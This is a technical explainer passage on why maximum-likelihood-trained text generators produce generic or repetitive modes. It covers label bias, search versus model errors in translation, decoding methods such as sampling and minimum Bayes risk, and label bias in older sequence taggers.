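# Label bias and the limits of maximum-likelihood training for sequence generation

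## How text generators are trained, and the generic output they produce

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of words. Chatbots, translation systems and writing assistants use such probabilities to choose one word after another. Developers fit nearly all of these models by maximum-likelihood training. They collect sequences that people wrote, called reference sequences, and adjust the model to give those sequences the highest possible probability. Developers still pretrain today's large language models this way.

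The most probable output of a model trained by maximum likelihood, called its mode, is often a poor text. It may be generic enough to fit almost any input, or it may repeat itself or stop too soon. Researchers disagree about why. One proposed cause is label bias, a concept from older work on labeling the words in a sentence. It concerns models whose probabilities sum to one at every step. Other proposed causes are the training loss, the training data, and the way programs search for an output.

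### From scores to probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No model could store a separate probability for every sentence, so it splits the probability of a sequence with the chain rule:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The rule holds exactly for any distribution over sequences. In translation or dialogue, every factor also depends on the input.

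Each factor is a next-token probability. To get it, the network computes a raw score, the logit $u_v$, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\frac{\exp(u_v)}{\sum_{w\in V}\exp(u_w)}$$

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. Under this local normalization, one token can gain probability only if other tokens at the same position lose it.

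In this example, the reference sequence is "she left early", without the special token that marks the end of a text. After "she left", the model has only three possible continuations, with logits of 2 for "home", 1 for "early" and 0 for "yesterday". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The full calculation below uses invented values for the first two steps.

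| Step | True tokens so far | Next reference token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | she | 0.400 | 0.916 |
| 2 | she | left | 0.700 | 0.357 |
| 3 | she left | early | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| Whole sequence | | | 0.0685 | 2.681 |

The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so its total loss is the sum of the token losses. Training lowers this total, which is the same as raising the probability of the sequence.

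The second column shows teacher forcing. Suppose the model gives "they" a probability of 0.5 at the first step, more than it gives "she". When generating text on its own, it might begin with "they". During training, however, the second prediction always starts from the true token "she", whatever the model predicted first. Training this way is efficient because all the contexts are known in advance, so a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can compute every step of a sequence in parallel. But the model is not trained to continue from its own mistakes.

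### Why maximum likelihood is the same as minimizing cross-entropy

Over $N$ reference sequences, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^{(i)})$$

Now group identical sequences together and write $q(x)$ for the share of the data that sequence $x$ makes up. The average becomes $-\sum_x q(x)\log p_\theta(x)$, which is the definition of the cross-entropy between data and model. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ splits it in two:

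$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p_\theta(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}}+\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}}_{\text{forward KL divergence}}$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model is from the data; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because entropy is constant, maximizing likelihood, minimizing cross-entropy and minimizing the forward KL divergence all give the same parameters. "Forward" means that the average is taken over the data, which makes the measure asymmetric.

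Suppose that in the data "she left" is followed by "home" 50% of the time, "early" 30% and "yesterday" 20%. The entropy of this distribution is 1.030 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the model's cross-entropy is 1.108 nats. The difference of 0.078 nats is the KL divergence, which is the most that further training could remove at this step. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.030 nats, because the writer's choice is uncertain.

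Researchers usually report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For "she left early" this is exp(2.681/3), or 2.44, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among 2.44 equally likely tokens.

### Choosing an output and scoring it

Training produces a probability distribution, and a separate procedure called decoding turns it into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises a choice. In the example, it starts with "they", which has a probability of 0.5. If the most probable next token has a probability of 0.3, the two tokens have a joint probability of 0.15, and adding more tokens cannot raise it. "She left home" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.665, or about 0.186, so greedy decoding misses the more probable sequence.

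Beam search reduces such errors by keeping the few best partial outputs at each step. With a beam width of two, it would keep both "they" and "she" after the first step and find "she left home", which is the mode here. Finding the mode exactly takes too much computation for real models, and beam search only approximates it.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to its probability, so "early" would follow "she left" about a quarter of the time. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "home" from 0.665 to 0.867, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose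 probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.95.

Developers have shifted toward sampling for open-ended writing. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes beam search as largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems. But greedy decoding is still widespread, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), which cites its use in Google's Gemini report.

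Evaluating generated text takes more than one metric. BLEU, a standard metric in translation, measures how many of an output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens, usually up to four) also occur in a human reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. It rewards similarity to the reference but does not detect dullness. Perplexity has a similar limitation. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) gives the example of a story in which a girl "takes the yacht to school". "Yacht" is far less probable than "bus", so the sentence scores worse, although a reader might well prefer it.

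Distinct-n measures diversity as the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of generated words. Seq-rep-n measures repetition as the share of n-grams in a text that repeat an earlier one, which is one minus the ratio of different n-grams to all n-grams. For example, "I am fine I am fine" has six words and five bigrams, three of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.5 and its seq-rep-2 is 0.4. Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so it is only suitable for comparing outputs of similar total length.

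### The symptom, as researchers first measured it

Dialogue systems showed the problem early. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a recurrent network on 20 million pairs of consecutive film subtitles and decoded it with a beam width of 200. Its top reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." For the question about age, that reply had an average log-likelihood of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five." The model also generated sensible answers, but ranked them much lower. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, a high rate for such varied data but far below its share of the top replies.

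Li and colleagues compared a similar network with an older statistical translation system on Twitter conversations. The older system had learned from about twice as much data. The network scored higher on BLEU, 4.31 to 3.60, but its output was less varied, with a distinct-2 score of 0.107 against 0.351. Greedy decoding raised the network's distinct-2 score to 0.148, so the wider search for probable replies had reduced variety.

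Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in longer text. Their paper, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, documents what the ordinary loss produces before proposing a change to it. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia, gave it openings of 50 tokens and had it continue greedily for 100 more. Repeated n-grams made up 43% of the continuations, compared with 0.5% in human text. On the test data, 52% of four-token runs were repeats with beam search, against 44% with greedy decoding. The repetition is unlikely to be due to an unusually weak model, since the model's perplexity of 25.64 was comparable to the 24.92 that the researchers cite for another published system.

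In a second measurement in the same paper, Welleck and colleagues gave the model human text as context, rather than its own output, and recorded only the most probable next token at each position. That token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the token the human writer used. The predictions covered 11,600 different tokens, while the human text had 18,900. The model predicted frequent tokens too often and rare ones too seldom. Some of this gap comes from comparing the model's single most probable prediction with human choices, which naturally vary.

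Holtzman and colleagues compared decoding methods on a single model, GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and counted a passage as looping if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under the model | Passages that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
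| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The same parameters produced loops in three quarters of the passages or in almost none, depending on the decoding method. Looping was more common in high-probability text. Beam search looks better than greedy decoding in the table largely because wider beams produce shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 Large tended to stop right after the prompt. The samples in the last row have a different fault. Their perplexity was nearly twice that of human text, whereas samples from a model that matched human text exactly would have about the same perplexity as human text.

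Loops are also self-reinforcing. In the same experiments, the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases tested, even random ones.

### What newer models do

These models are small by the standards of 2026, and few researchers have repeated the measurements on current base models (models that have only been pretrained). Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, come close with Pythia, an open family of base models. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter version the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences and had it continue each one using greedy decoding. It fell into repetition in 82% of cases.

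Zheng and Li (2026) report in *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* that when Qwen3-8B, a more recent and larger model, continued Wikipedia text greedily, 35.84% of four-token runs were repeats. They give no human baseline, but a rough one is the 0.6% that Welleck and colleagues found in similar Wikipedia text. The 35.84% figure probably does not describe a pure base model, because the name Qwen3-8B normally refers to the version trained further after pretraining.

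Results on ordinary tasks look much better. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models, Qwen3-8B-base, Qwen3-14B-base and Gemma-2-27B. Loop rates were between 0 and 3.3% on a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level questions. The competition had thirty problems, so 3.3% there is one problem. On 700 problems that the researchers built to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi, the rates were 16 to 22%.

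Under sampling too, how often a model loops depends on the kind of text it generates. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports loops in 20.8% of structured outputs from Qwen3-4B at its default settings and in none of its prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16.1% for structured outputs and 7.2% for prose.

Loops have returned in a severe form in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that, at low temperature, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. QwQ-32B, another model of the larger size, looped in only 4%, and several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little.

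Evidence on word frequency comes mostly from chat models. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that generated texts had less variety in rare and specialized words than human texts on all nine datasets it examined, though in eight of them the generated texts were rewrites of human ones. Decoding also affects variety. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), lexical diversity was close to the human level at a temperature of 1.0 but below it between 0.5 and 0.7. Differences in longer patterns persist in recent systems. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared novels with generated texts of the same length from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The statistics of repeated sequences were stable across the novels but shifted with model size in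 the generated texts. Because all of these models were trained further after pretraining, such results cannot show how much of the difference maximum-likelihood training causes.

### Candidate causes

The literature offers at least ten explanations, and several of them could hold at once.

- People avoid stating the obvious, so human text would not be the most probable text even under a perfect model, as Holtzman and colleagues conjecture.
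- Dull replies resemble one another while specific replies all differ, so probability piles up on the dull ones, an idea from the thesis *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020).
- A locally normalized model with a partial view of its input cannot lower the score of an earlier choice when later evidence speaks against it, which is label bias in the strict sense.
- A locally normalized model may favor paths with few plausible continuations, which some writers also call label bias, in a looser sense.
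- The likelihood loss fits the whole distribution and pays little attention to which token ranks first, according to Welleck and colleagues.
- Training uses true prefixes while generation continues from the model's own, possibly faulty, prefixes, a mismatch known as exposure bias.
- Repetition in the training data teaches repetition, one of two rival accounts that Vera Zúñiga (2026) sets side by side in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*.
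- The trained network contains circuits that copy earlier text, which is the other account.
- When the right next step is hard to learn, its probability spreads over many look-alikes and an easy, repetitive step comes out on top, as Pipis and colleagues propose.
- Later training on human preferences or rewards may concentrate probability on a narrow range of safe answers.

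## Why the most probable output can be generic even when the model is right

Suppose people answer a question in 101 ways: 100 specific replies, each with a probability of 0.97%, and "I don't know", with a probability of 3%. Further training cannot improve a model that matches these probabilities exactly. A program that samples from this model gives a specific reply 97% of the time, just as people do. A program that picks the most probable answer says "I don't know" every time, because 3% is more than 0.97%.

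The generic reply can be the most probable one even with a small share of the probability. If $n$ specific replies divide the rest equally, the generic reply is the most probable as soon as its share exceeds $1/(n+1)$. With 100 specific replies the threshold is 0.99%, and with 1,000 it is 0.1%. "I don't know" had a 0.45% share in Li and colleagues' film subtitles, so 222 equally probable specific replies would be enough to make it the most probable reply.

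Specific replies split their probability partly because they differ in content and partly because the same content can be worded in many ways. Someone aged 25 can say "Twenty-five", "I'm 25" or "I turned 25 in May", while people repeat "I don't know" word for word. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of wording with "computer" and "PC", which split probability although they mean the same thing. Suppose the 100 replies are ten meanings with ten wordings each. Every meaning then has 9.7%, and a program that added up the probabilities of each meaning's wordings before choosing would pick a specific answer. If all 100 replies differ in content, this does not help.

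Competition between wordings does not always change which answer is most probable. For multiple-choice questions, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the top choice stays the same if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two choices. If the top choice has 50%, the runner-up 35% and the unlisted strings 10%, the runner-up would reach only 45% even if every unlisted string were a synonym of it.

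The mode becomes even less typical as outputs get longer. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, and nearly all runs have between 45 and 75 heads. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calls the mode of such a distribution "systematically atypical". A text made only of the most probable choices is monotonous in the same way, even if each choice is reasonable.

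### Search errors and model errors in translation

Machine translation is a good place to test this because researchers have computed exact modes there. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the output with the highest probability, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. A search error can hide a model error, because the decoder doesn't output a bad mode that it fails to find.

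Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured both. Their exact search relies on the fact that adding a token can only lower an output's probability. They first ran beam search to get a complete translation and its probability. Then they explored all other translations branch by branch, dropping a branch as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far. The best translation at the end of the search must be the mode. They used this search with a Transformer to translate 2,169 English news sentences that had German references.

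| Decoding | BLEU | Length ratio | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation (the mode) was the empty string. Beam search scored well because it usually failed to find the mode. Even with a width of 100, it missed the mode for 53.6% of the sentences. A larger Transformer still had empty modes for 25.8%. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, nearly all modes were empty.

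Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model has a built-in bias toward short outputs, which some researchers trace to label bias. But its translations of normal length were fine. When exact search was limited to outputs as long as the reference, it scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search, on the 48% of sentences where this slower search finished in time.

*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) suggests that the number of valid outputs matters a great deal. It compares the same Transformer architecture trained on translation and on grammar correction. A sentence has many good translations but few good corrections, and human references for the same input differed much more in translation. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction quality levelled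 off at a width of about 10, and beyond that width beam search always found the mode. On average, the most probable correction held 40% of the probability. Both models normalize their scores at every step and were trained by maximum likelihood, so neither property is enough on its own to produce a bad mode.

### Whether the mode represents the model

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that researchers had drawn the wrong conclusion from bad modes. (MAP decoding means searching for the mode.) They say that a mode with almost none of the probability reveals little about the rest of the distribution. For example, a model whose mode is an empty translation can still produce translations of the right average length.

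They tested this by sampling from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English in both directions. On text held out from the training data, the samples were close to the human references in length, word frequencies and word order. Beam search outputs differed more from the references on nearly every measure and were usually too short. The models' distributions were also very flat. A thousand samples covered 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala texts from a new domain. The empty string appeared at least once in a thousand samples for 7% to 29% of the held-out sentences, and 1.2 times on average in those cases.

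These results support the claim that the mode is a poor summary of the model's distribution, but samples can match the statistics of human text without being good translations individually. On German–English news, a random sample scored 23.6 on METEOR, which measures similarity to the reference translation, while beam search scored 37.1.

### Bad modes from a few bad training examples

Yoshida and two colleagues accept that a perfect model can have a bad mode, but they do not give up on the mode. In *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023), they blame small amounts of degenerate training data. Suppose an input has $N$ equally probable good outputs, and errors replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples with one of ten bad outputs. Each good output then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/10$, so a bad output is the mode when

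$$\varepsilon>\frac{10}{N+10}$$

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, up to a third of the data can be wrong before a bad translation becomes the most probable output. For a scientific abstract that could be written in $2^{100}$ ways, the limit is a fraction of about $7.9\times10^{-30}$. One bad example in a trillion would far exceed that limit, although a reader who sampled from the model would almost never see a bad output.

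Yoshida and colleagues then computed exact modes for several models, including the base model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Story completion | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (from LLaMA-7B) | Instructions | 16% |
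| Guanaco (from LLaMA-7B) | Instructions | 7.7% |

The pattern across inputs fits this account. The translation model gave the empty string less probability for longer sentences, yet longer sentences had empty modes more often, because the number of good translations grows so fast with length that each one loses probability faster than the empty string does. LLaMA-7B's non-empty modes were mostly responses to factual questions with one right answer.

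Their remedy is to search for the most probable output that has a given property, such as a certain length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the mode was the empty string, with a probability of 0.037%. The most probable output of 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with 0.007%. In both translation and story completion, the most probable outputs of a fixed length were nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient. The 12-token translation is good even though it is less probable than the empty string, which weakens the argument that a mode with very little probability is arbitrary. In the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but asks what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful.

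The evidence for the remedy has limits. Exact search at a fixed length was feasible only up to 12 tokens. Fixing the length also does not exclude other bad modes, and LLaMA-7B's modes often repeated the prompt. For that model, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search guided by a classifier that predicts whether an unfinished output will turn out well. Human raters preferred the guided outputs in 55% of cases and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5%. But the classifier was trained on general quality scores, so it did more than remove degenerate outputs.

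The exact searches also don't show why some modes are empty. If one in every thousand samples is empty, the cause could be faulty lines in the training data or a small error in the model's estimates. But people do say "I don't know," so a developer can exclude it only by deciding that generic replies are unwanted.

### Finding the mode is hard in principle

Exact search worked in these experiments because most branches quickly became too improbable, but no efficient method can be expected to work for every model. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the most probable sentence is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

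The proof starts from one of these problems, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables has an assignment that makes it true. Pachet and Roy build a model that encodes the formula.

1. The model first writes $m$ random bits, one for each variable. Every assignment therefore has probability $2^{-m}$.
2. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the sentence at once, and the complete sentence keeps the probability $2^{-m}$.
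3. If not, the model adds one of two extra symbols, each with probability ½, and then ends. Each of these sentences has probability $2^{-m-1}$.

Whenever a satisfying assignment exists, the mode encodes one, so a fast way to find the mode would also solve satisfiability quickly. Each next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, and only the search over whole sentences is hard. As with the 100 replies, sentences that encode wrong assignments are less probable because each wrong assignment splits its probability over two endings.

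The problem remains NP-hard when the output must have a fixed length, as in the searches of Yoshida and colleagues. An older paper, *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017), proves that no algorithm can find the most probable string for every recurrent network. If the network's probabilities sum to one over finite strings, the problem becomes solvable, but it is still NP-complete for strings of limited length. These are all worst-case results. Stahlberg and Byrne found the exact mode for every sentence in their test set, and models with a small fixed memory, such as simple Markov models, allow efficient exact search.

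### Decoding without the mode

If the distribution is good and only its mode is bad, a developer can leave training alone and change the decoder. The simplest option is to sample, usually with truncation. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate the benefit of truncation using a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling error. The mode has no errors, but samples contain ten on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. Top-k and nucleus sampling remove many such improbable tokens.

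However, truncation does not remove a generic reply, because that reply is not in the improbable tail. The table shows the effect of common settings on the 100-replies example, with each reply treated as a single token.

| Decoding | Share of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.0% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 3.2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 8.7% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 25.6% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 47.8% |
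| Mode | 100% |

Real decoders apply these settings to one token at a time, which can give a different result from applying them to whole replies. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates this with a two-token example, adapted here. Suppose the first token "a" leads to one reply with a probability of 40%, and "b" leads to two replies with probabilities of 30% each. Raising the probability of each whole reply to the fourth power and rescaling gives "a" a share of 61%. Applying a temperature of 0.25 to the first token instead gives "b" a share of 84%, because the probabilities of its two replies are added before sharpening.

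Sampling also reproduces any errors in the model's distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared how closely models' repeated outputs followed a target distribution. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, outputs from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen were 0.15 to 0.34 further from the target than outputs from their base models. The base models were not reliable either.

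Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses samples differently. It draws several outputs and picks the one that is most similar, on average, to the others:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\big(y^{(s)},h\big)$$

Here $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}$ are the samples, $\mathcal H$ is the set of candidates, usually the same samples, and $u$ measures similarity. If $u$ is 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise, the method is again a search for the mode. If $u$ gives partial credit, similar replies add to each other's scores. In the 100-replies example, suppose that any two specific replies have a similarity of 0.3 and that "I don't know" has a similarity of 0 to each of them. With enough samples, a specific reply scores 0.0097 + 0.9603 × 0.3, or about 0.30, and "I don't know" scores 0.03.

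Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the similarity measure. The last column shows the score they would have gotten by always picking the best of the 30 samples.

| Test text | Beam search | One sample | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held-out | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German, news | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, held-out | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
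| Nepali and Sinhala, new domain | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The method beat single samples in every test, and it beat beam search for the two languages with little training data. The evaluation somewhat favors the method, because METEOR both selected and scored the outputs. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 30 samples require about 900 comparisons. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the usual version can do no better than the best output the model generated.

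Another weakness appears in open-ended tasks, where an output that is fairly similar to all the others may be a compromise that suits nobody. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a support agent who must send either repair steps for a router or an email asking for a replacement, but not both. The standard method picked a reply that mixed the two.

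To measure this, they generated 350,000 replies to 3,000 prompts, with each reply belonging to a known group, such as questions or statements, or lists or paragraphs. The chosen reply was the best in its own group in only 36% or 48% of cases, depending on the similarity measure. Comparing replies mainly with others of the same kind raised these figures considerably. On one benchmark, ignoring weak similarities raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, as judged by another language model. The best gains on the other two benchmarks were 0.5 and 3.1 points.

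### How the mode behaves in newer models

Researchers now usually move outputs toward higher probability and check whether they improve, rather than computing the exact mode. In mathematics and programming, they often do. Karan and Du sampled whole outputs $y$ from the distribution $p(y)^\alpha$, rescaled to sum to one. A larger $\alpha$ shifts probability toward the mode. Their program repeatedly rewrites the output from a random position onward and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability.

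With $\alpha=4$, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems rose from 49.6% to 74.8% without additional training. Ordinary low-temperature sampling gave 69.0%, and reinforcement learning on similar problems gave 78.5%. Larger values of $\alpha$ did slightly worse than 4, so the best outputs were highly probable but not necessarily the most probable.

Whether sharpening helps depends on the question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive how the probability $P$ of a correct answer changes with $\alpha$:

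$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

$\delta(\alpha)$ is the average log-probability of correct outputs minus that of incorrect ones, both measured under the sharpened distribution. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, $\delta$ approaches the difference in log-probability between the most probable correct output and the most probable incorrect one. If correct outputs are more probable on average but the most probable output is wrong, sharpening can therefore help at first and then do harm. In a trial with 20 problems, the best $\alpha$ differed from problem to problem.

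Other tests give less support for choosing high-probability outputs. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) found that widening beam search from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for a Llama model and 3.9 for a Mistral model, and left a Qwen model's accuracy unchanged. The standard error for Llama at width 4 was 3.4 points, so its loss is uncertain. When a separate model scored the partial solutions instead, the same search raised accuracy for all three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

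*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used probability to sort answers into correct and incorrect. Very improbable answers were usually wrong, but a cutoff that kept only the most probable answers rejected many correct ones. The paper recommends using probability to filter out bad outputs rather than maximizing it.

Splitting also affects reasoning, because several solutions can lead to the same answer. Suppose three correct solutions have a probability of 20% each, one wrong solution has 30%, and many improbable ones share the rest. The correct answer has a total probability of 60%, but sharpening with $\alpha=4$ raises the wrong solution to about 63%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports losses of this kind from sharpening the distribution before taking a majority vote over eight solutions. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations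 of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

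## Label bias in its original setting of sequence tagging

Label bias prevents some models from matching their data exactly, whereas a poor mode can occur even in a model that does. Researchers discovered label bias in sequence tagging, where a program assigns a label, or tag, to each item of an input. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the items are the words of a sentence and the labels are categories such as noun and verb.

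Tagging is simpler than text generation in two ways. The output has the same length as the input, so it cannot end too early. The Viterbi algorithm also finds the model's most probable tag sequence exactly and quickly, so mistakes in the output are model errors, not search errors.

### Choosing each label from the previous one

For many years the usual tagger was the hidden Markov model, which describes how labels and words could arise together:

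$$p(x,y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_{i-1})\,p(x_i\mid y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the observation at position $i$, such as a word, and $y_i$ is its label. The model draws each label given the previous label, and then draws a word given that label. Overlapping clues, such as a capital letter or the ending "-ing", are hard to add because the model must assign probabilities to the observations, and so would have to represent how these clues depend on one another.

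McCallum, Freitag and Pereira (2000), in *Maximum Entropy Markov Models for Information Extraction and Segmentation*, avoided this difficulty. Their maximum entropy Markov model takes the observations as given and predicts only the labels:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_{i-1},x_i),\qquad p(y_i\mid y_{i-1},x_i)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_k\lambda_k f_k(y_{i-1},y_i,x_i)\right)}{Z(y_{i-1},x_i)}$$

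Each feature $f_k$ represents one clue. For example, it might be 1 if the word ends in "-ing" and the label is "verb", and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weight $\lambda_k$. The denominator sums the numerator over all possible labels at position $i$, so this is the softmax function again, and the model is locally normalized. Training uses the true previous label, as in teacher forcing.

To tag a sentence, a program runs the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps the best path to each possible label at every position and discards the rest. No discarded path could have become the best path for the whole sentence, because the last label is the only part of a path that affects the probability of the next label.

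In an early test, the new model divided lists of frequently asked questions into their parts. Its precision, the share of its predictions that were correct, was twice that of a hidden Markov model, and it also found more of the right answers.

### Conservation of score mass

The flaw was already known from speech recognition. Bottou's doctoral thesis, *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste* (1991), described it for a related family of models that also predict each state from the previous state and the observation. A state is a point on a path through the model, and in the simplest taggers it is the current label.

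Probability can be thought of as a mass that flows through the states. A mass of 1 enters at the start, and each state divides what it receives among its possible successors. The shares sum to one, so all the mass that arrives at a state must leave it. Bottou called this the "conservation of score mass". An observation can affect which successors get the mass, but not the total amount the state passes on.

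Suppose a path has a probability of 0.3, and the next word makes no sense after the labels chosen so far. The word is good evidence that the path is wrong, so the total probability of its continuations should fall. But the model can only divide the 0.3 among the possible next labels. Label bias, in the strict sense, is this inability to lower the total in response to later words.

Conservation also favors states with few successors, which is label bias in the loose sense. Suppose one state receives a mass of 0.4 and has one successor, while another receives 0.6 and divides it equally among three. The path through the first state has a probability of 0.4, and each path through the second has 0.2. The model may still be entirely correct, as in the earlier example of 100 specific replies that split their probability.

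*Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) introduced the name "label bias" and described both effects together. The term also has two unrelated meanings. In fairness research it refers to skewed or prejudiced training labels, and in work on prompting it refers to a language model's preference for certain answer labels.

Bottou and Le Cun (2005), in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition*, give a practical example of the strict sense. A program that reads checks cuts the image of an amount into pieces and passes each piece to a character recognizer. If a cut is in the wrong place, a piece may show half a digit. The recognizer's probabilities for the possible characters sum to one, so they cannot indicate that the piece is not a character, which would be a reason to cut somewhere else.

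The remedy was to let the recognizer give low scores to every character, and to normalize only over complete readings of the check. In *Structured Learning Systems*, Bottou credits Burges and Denker with finding a probabilistic solution in 1994. Banks began using the resulting check reader in 1996. On 646 machine-printed business checks, it read 82% correctly, while the previous system read 68% correctly. Both had 1% errors. The researchers don't report how much of the gain came from the change in normalization.

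### Why "rob" comes out as "rib"

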